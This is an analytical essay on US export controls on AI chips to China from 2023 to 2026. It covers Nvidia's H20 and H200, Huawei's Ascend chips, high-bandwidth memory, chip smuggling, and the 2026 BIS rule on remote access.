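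Some published comparisons exaggerate the H20's weakness. Tom's Hardware compared the H20's 148 trillion operations with the H100's 1,979 trillion, and TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) gives a 13-fold gap between the H20 and the H200, a later chip with the same processor die as the H100. Both comparisons appear to include sparsity, which the export test ignores, for the faster chip but not for the H20. Without sparsity for either chip, the ratio is about 6.7.

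The H20 shows that the revision limited China's access to chips for training but still allowed sales of capable chips for inference. The US government did not restrict these sales until 2025.

### How Nvidia and AMD responded

On the day of the announcement, Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new requirement covered the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090, a gaming card. The rule also applied to customers in countries such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to companies anywhere with Chinese parents. Nvidia still expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand elsewhere was strong. Most of the rule was due to take effect on 17 November, and the company was hurrying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before then. But Fortune (2023) reported that officials had told Nvidia by 24 October that the restrictions on its main data-centre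 chips applied immediately.

AMD still sought to sell an AI chip in China after the revision, though Rhodium Group judged that the revision had ended the company's plans for possible China versions of its MI250 and MI300 chips. On 5 March 2024, Lee and Hawkins (2024) reported in *AMD, like Nvidia, tried to make a weaker chip* that AMD had asked the Commerce Department to clear a processor for Chinese customers, which people familiar with the matter called the MI309. Officials replied that it was still too powerful to sell without a licence. The article brings the number of Lee's known stories on the chip controls to eight.

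Lee and Hawkins relied on anonymous sources, and neither AMD nor BIS commented on the substance. They gave no specifications, so it is unclear whether the MI309 exceeded the licence thresholds or fell into the lower tier, where BIS had discretion to object. AMD had more reason to try to sell to China than in 2022, because it had launched the MI300 line in December 2023 to compete with Nvidia. Lee and Hawkins also reported that Tencent and Baidu had said they held enough restricted Nvidia chips to keep improving their chatbots for another year or two, which would have delayed the effect of any new rule.

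### The packaging gap

The October revision also made it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made abroad. The US added Biren and Moore Threads, two start-ups that hoped to rival Nvidia, to its Entity List at the same time, putting their access to TSMC's factories in Taiwan in doubt. This made domestic manufacturing, and therefore packaging, more important.

In late 2023, Lee, King and colleagues at Bloomberg returned to the subject of Lee's July story in *A new front is opening up in the US-China conflict over chips*. They pointed out that the United States had placed no sanctions on packaging, a business in which China was already strong. They cited the Semiconductor Industry Association's figure that China had 38 percent of the world's assembly, testing and packaging market, more than any other country. The United States had 3 percent of packaging capacity, according to Intel.

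In July Lee and Baptista had put China's share of packaging and testing at about a quarter, using an estimate from Dongguan Securities. Neither story explains how its source measured the market. Both figures mostly reflect routine work, such as enclosing a finished chip and connecting it to a circuit board, so they are a poor measure of China's ability to package an AI processor. The Bloomberg reporters noted that China lagged behind Taiwan and the United States in advanced packaging.

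The people the reporters quoted differed mainly in how much they expected from packaging. Jim McGregor of the consultancy Tirias Research thought it "could help them bridge the gap", and Charles Shum of Bloomberg Intelligence called it a "pivotal solution". The reporters were more cautious, writing that packaging could not make China competitive with the most advanced American chips but could give it faster and cheaper systems. A manufacturer could save its scarce advanced silicon for the most important part of a product and use older technology for jobs such as managing a battery. This works well for a phone, but an AI chip is almost entirely processor and memory, so it has few minor jobs that older technology could do.

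The Commerce Department said it had not restricted chip assembly, testing and packaging because sanctions would disrupt supply chains without reducing the risks to national security. The supply-chain argument was persuasive, given how much of the world's packaging took place in China. The security argument was harder to reconcile with commerce secretary Gina Raimondo's testimony that as chips reached their physical limits "all the special sauce is in the packaging". It was also doubtful because a shortage of capacity for CoWoS, a TSMC packaging method, was holding back production of Nvidia's AI chips.

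### Later controls and Huawei's chips

In December 2024 the US government introduced new country-wide limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and some of the equipment used to make it, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. HBM is a stack of memory chips joined by vertical wires that run through the silicon, and methods such as CoWoS place it right beside the processor. Every leading AI chip needs HBM, which is itself a product of advanced packaging. Huawei had been buying its supply abroad, mostly from Samsung. The new rules did not restrict ordinary packaging.

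Huawei's recent products show how much computing power a company can gain by joining chips together. Patel and colleagues had heard in October 2023 that Huawei's next AI processor would use chiplets and HBM. Huawei has since gone further by linking whole processors. According to SemiAnalysis, its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips, each with about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. The system uses five times as many chips as Nvidia's comparable system and has almost twice the total computing power. Most of that gain comes from networking, but the approach needs many chips, which Huawei struggles to make. Epoch AI, a research group, reported a target of 400,000 Ascend 910 processors for 2025 and a high rate of defects.

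Memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to widen from nearly three times to nine. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

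These estimates support the Commerce Department's view that ordinary packaging was the wrong target. Huawei can package chips, but it is short of good memory and processors. The department's mistake was to leave HBM unrestricted for more than two years after the first controls, while Chinese companies bought huge quantities of it.

It is not yet clear whether Shi's forecast about stacking will prove right. Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area without better manufacturing equipment. Epoch AI does not expect an Ascend chip that uses this method until 2030.

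## Nvidia's case against the controls and the policy changes of 2025 and 2026

On 21 May 2025, Lee and her Bloomberg colleague Vlad Savov reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called the US export controls on China "a failure". Huang was speaking at Computex, a trade show in Taipei, a few weeks after the US government restricted the H20, the best AI chip Nvidia could still sell to Chinese customers. Their story is the latest of the eight on the chip controls known to be Lee's, and other reporters have covered the policy changes since.

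### What Huang was objecting to

Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. On 14 April, the government told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. The Commerce Department applied the same requirement to AMD's MI308.

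Officials told Nvidia they worried that Chinese buyers would put H20s into a supercomputer, since the chip's fast memory and links made it useful for that purpose. The Institute for Progress, which wanted the chip restricted, argued that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model, very likely breaking the 2022 supercomputer rule. It thought DeepSeek's training cluster had probably broken the rule too. The claim about DeepSeek is doubtful if the cluster held only the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek described, because at the H800's published 32-bit speed they would reach about half the rule's limit.

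In May the Trump administration dropped a much broader measure, the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued shortly before leaving office in January 2025. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) describes the rule's three groups of countries: allies that could buy freely, countries such as China to which sales were essentially banned, and everyone else, who faced quotas and heavy paperwork. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* (2025) reports that Huang praised the decision in Taipei, saying Trump had realised that the old rules pursued "exactly the wrong goal".

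### Huang's argument

Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Trying to Best Serve Chinese Market Despite US Export Controls* (2025) quotes Huang as saying that Nvidia had "nearly 95%" of the Chinese market before the Biden administration's curbs and now had "only 50%", with Chinese technology making up the rest. In his view, Chinese AI research had continued anyway, so Nvidia had lost a lot of revenue "and nothing changed". In remarks reported by Quartz, he said the controls had also helped his competitors by giving talented local companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support to accelerate their development". He concluded that the United States should sell as much of its technology abroad as it could.

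Huang had a financial interest in this conclusion. Brookings estimates that the H20 earned Nvidia $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024, and the April restriction had just cut off those sales. The market-share figures are also his own. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024. If its share nearly halved over roughly the same period, the market must have grown more than fivefold. Much of what Chinese suppliers gained was therefore new demand, which Nvidia could not meet with its best chips.

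His two main claims are hard to reconcile. If the controls greatly accelerated Chinese chipmaking, they did change something, and they left Chinese AI unharmed only if domestic chips made up for everything Nvidia couldn't sell. Market share can't show whether that happened, because it measures who supplies the chips, not whether there are enough.

The administration had already sided with Huang on exports to the rest of the world by dropping the diffusion rule, but it had not done so on exports to China. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told Bloomberg that both parties were still broadly concerned about what could happen to the chips once they were physically inside China.

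### From the H20 to the H200

Within two months the Commerce Department reversed itself and said it would license the H20. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China. But Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. According to Brookings, the reversal led to no sales.

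Albergotti (2025) reported in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* that some White House officials had concluded that China's refusal of the H20 helped Huawei by sparing it competition from the chip. They hoped Beijing would accept a better one. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25 percent cut.

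BIS released the rule that put this into effect on 13 January 2026. *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), sets out its terms. The rule caps TPP at 21,000 and memory bandwidth at 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters may ship to China at most half as many of each chip as they ship to customers in the United States. They must also certify that the sales will not delay any American order and that the chips will not be used for military or intelligence purposes. Applications that meet these conditions get a case-by-case review instead of the old presumption of denial.

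McGuire says the newly eligible chips are 13 times as powerful as those previously permitted. That is true only if one compares the new ceiling with a TPP of 1,600, the lowest threshold in the 2023 test. The H200 is 6.7 times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had already been selling.

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its 25 percent through a tariff on imports. The rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they go to China, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to enter the country first. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that a presidential proclamation put a 25 percent tariff on covered chips that enter on their way to foreign customers.

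McGuire and CNAS both opposed the rule and estimated how many chips it might allow. McGuire estimated that the cap would allow about a million H200s, which would raise the computing power China installed in 2026 by 250 percent. This implies that Chinese factories would otherwise supply the equivalent of about 400,000 H200s. CNAS put the cap at almost 900,000, more than twice the expected Chinese output, so the two estimates of domestic production roughly agree.

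### What China actually bought

Chinese companies wanted the H200 much more than their government did. By January 2026 they had reportedly ordered about two million, five times the year's expected domestic output. That month, Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that the chips were "not permitted" to enter, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that a US official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China.

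American licences were not the main obstacle. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) describes a congressional report that found BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips by 11 May, about a quarter of the number requested. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said "very few" H200s had been shipped, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

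By August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 H200s each. The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* reports that Beijing wanted the chips kept outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers. The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned data centres outside China. Hong Kong was the obvious place to satisfy both governments, because US export rules count it as part of China but it lies outside the mainland's customs border. Engineers on the mainland could use the chips there over a network.

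Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If these were all H200s sold at $25,000 to $30,000 each, Nvidia sold 80,000 to 96,000 chips, not far below what Chinese factories were expected to produce in a quarter. Brookings had written in June that US companies had "exactly zero market share" in China and no prospect of recovering, which proved premature.

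It may still prove right. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive while Huang was briefly away, said the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more. She did not explain why.

### Delay and substitution

Chip controls can delay Chinese AI by keeping companies short of computing power. They can also push China to replace American chips with its own, in which case the United States loses sales and influence over the developers who write software for the chips. Evidence of one effect does not rule out the other, though people often argue about the two as if they were the same.

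Brookings makes the fullest recent case that China is already replacing American chips with its own. It argues that Chinese officials learned from the H20 episode not to rely on American chips, because Washington approved the H20 and then restricted it once DeepSeek's success made it popular. DeepSeek has since optimised its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and in June 2026 Beijing drafted a $295 billion plan for domestic AI data centres. Brookings also quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks large H200 purchases would give Chinese developers less incentive to adapt their software to local hardware. American companies worry that developers who have already adapted their software have less reason to return to Nvidia.

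ITIF, another Washington think tank, had warned when the H20 restriction came in that it would create openings for Chinese competitors (ITIF 2025). Its case rests partly on describing the H20 as comparable to the H100, which is badly wrong for training but more accurate for running finished models.

The harder problem for this side is showing that export controls caused China's move to domestic chips. Brookings compares Beijing's approach to chips with its treatment of Visa and Mastercard, which it kept out of domestic payments for years while China UnionPay built a rival network. The comparison is a good one, but it undercuts the claim that the controls are to blame. China blocked the card companies because it wanted a national champion, not because of any American restriction, and it may have wanted one in chips whatever Washington did. Beijing's resistance to the H20 and H200 after the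 US had offered them suggests that lifting the controls would not by itself restore Nvidia's old position. The controls probably sped up the move to domestic chips, but nobody has shown by how much.

The evidence for delay is more direct. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). He had a policy to defend, but he also warned that China was "catching up quickly". David Feith of the Hudson Institute calculates from public data that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, released in 2026, is still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

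Chinese executives describe the same shortage. Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, said in May 2025, the month of Huang's speech, that limited chips and computing resources were "the most severe problem". The order for two million H200s also suggests a shortage, since companies with enough domestic chips would have had little reason to place it. Brookings accepts that a lack of computing power has left Chinese models months behind American ones, but argues that this gap matters less than how widely a country uses AI.

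Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also grants that the controls limit Chinese computing power, but argues that companies such as DeepSeek have adapted by making their models more efficient. That is true, but American companies can use the same methods on more chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* presents a stronger challenge. It credits the United States with 14.3 million AI chips and China with 4.6 million, a threefold lead before accounting for quality, but argues that this is the wrong comparison because China needs only enough chips in one place for a single company to match the best American models. CSIS thinks China has enough to equal the leading training runs, which use roughly 100,000 chips. On this view, the shortage would limit experiments and the spread of AI services in China more than it would hold back the best Chinese model.

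The controls seem to have caused a delay so far, and substitution has not gone far enough to cancel it. The forecasts are less clear than either side suggests because they measure different things. Feith expects the quality gap between individual chips to widen, while Epoch AI, whose estimates also favour Nvidia, expects Huawei to narrow the gap in the total supply of usable memory. Both could happen at once. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) took a similar position a year earlier. It credited the controls with a commanding American lead but doubted whether that lead would last.

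### Smuggled, owned abroad or rented

All of this assumes that computing power is as excludable as Sastry and colleagues argued, so that the controls keep it from Chinese users. But anyone who has a chip can smuggle it into China, ship it to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, or rent it to Chinese users over the internet.

Huang used to dismiss the possibility that AI chips were being diverted into China. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he told Droulers (2025), in *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*, four days before Lee and Savov's story. He pointed out that Nvidia's newest system weighed nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack, a weak argument because freight companies move two-ton machines every day. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips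 in it," according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules.

Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies may have obtained far more chips without any smuggling. After the diffusion rule was withdrawn in May 2025, it was unclear whether these subsidiaries needed licences. The Commerce Department did not say until 31 May 2026 that it would enforce the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China, wherever their units were. South China Morning Post's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments* cites one anonymous industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips had been obtained this way, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is more powerful than the H200. Even 200,000 Blackwells would amount to more than half of China's expected domestic output for 2026.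 Brookings, by contrast, thinks the reported evasion is too small to show that China relies on American chips.

A Chinese company such as Alibaba can rent AI chips in a foreign company's data centre and use them without anyone smuggling them into China. Megaspeed of Singapore, the company at the centre of the Senate hearing, bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips and had Alibaba as its main customer, according to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). Suppliers needed no licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang testified Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips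 into China, and that the Justice Department is investigating.

BIS restricted this arrangement with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China. The cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 had about 32 million TPP, so the supplier or operator would need a licence before a Chinese company could rent an equally powerful cluster abroad. Linked data centres count together towards the threshold, so operators can't avoid it by splitting a large cluster between buildings.

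The same rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except those to qualifying American companies, and formally removes most of the diffusion rule. In July Kessler had told Congress that the diffusion rule was not worth replacing. The new licence requirement for five countries is narrower than the diffusion rule's worldwide tiers, but it revives the idea that controlling sales to China requires controlling sales to other countries.

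Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". McGuire welcomed the rule but pointed out that Chinese companies' affiliates inside the United States can still buy AI chips without a licence. He expects Congress to pass three further measures by the end of the year, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would write the restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months.

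Suppliers can therefore deny computing power to particular users only if they know who is using it, and they cannot learn that from the chip itself. Sanders, an analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, thinks technology that verifies a chip's location could make smuggling negligible. He adds that the controls work even with present levels of smuggling because they make chips costlier and harder for China to get. Location checks would not, however, identify a Chinese customer who rents a chip in Malaysia. To identify such customers, officials depend on what data-centre operators tell them. Operators that were already providing computing power above the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Their applications should give BIS a better count of the chips that Chinese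 companies use abroad, a number that the senators could not get from Huang.
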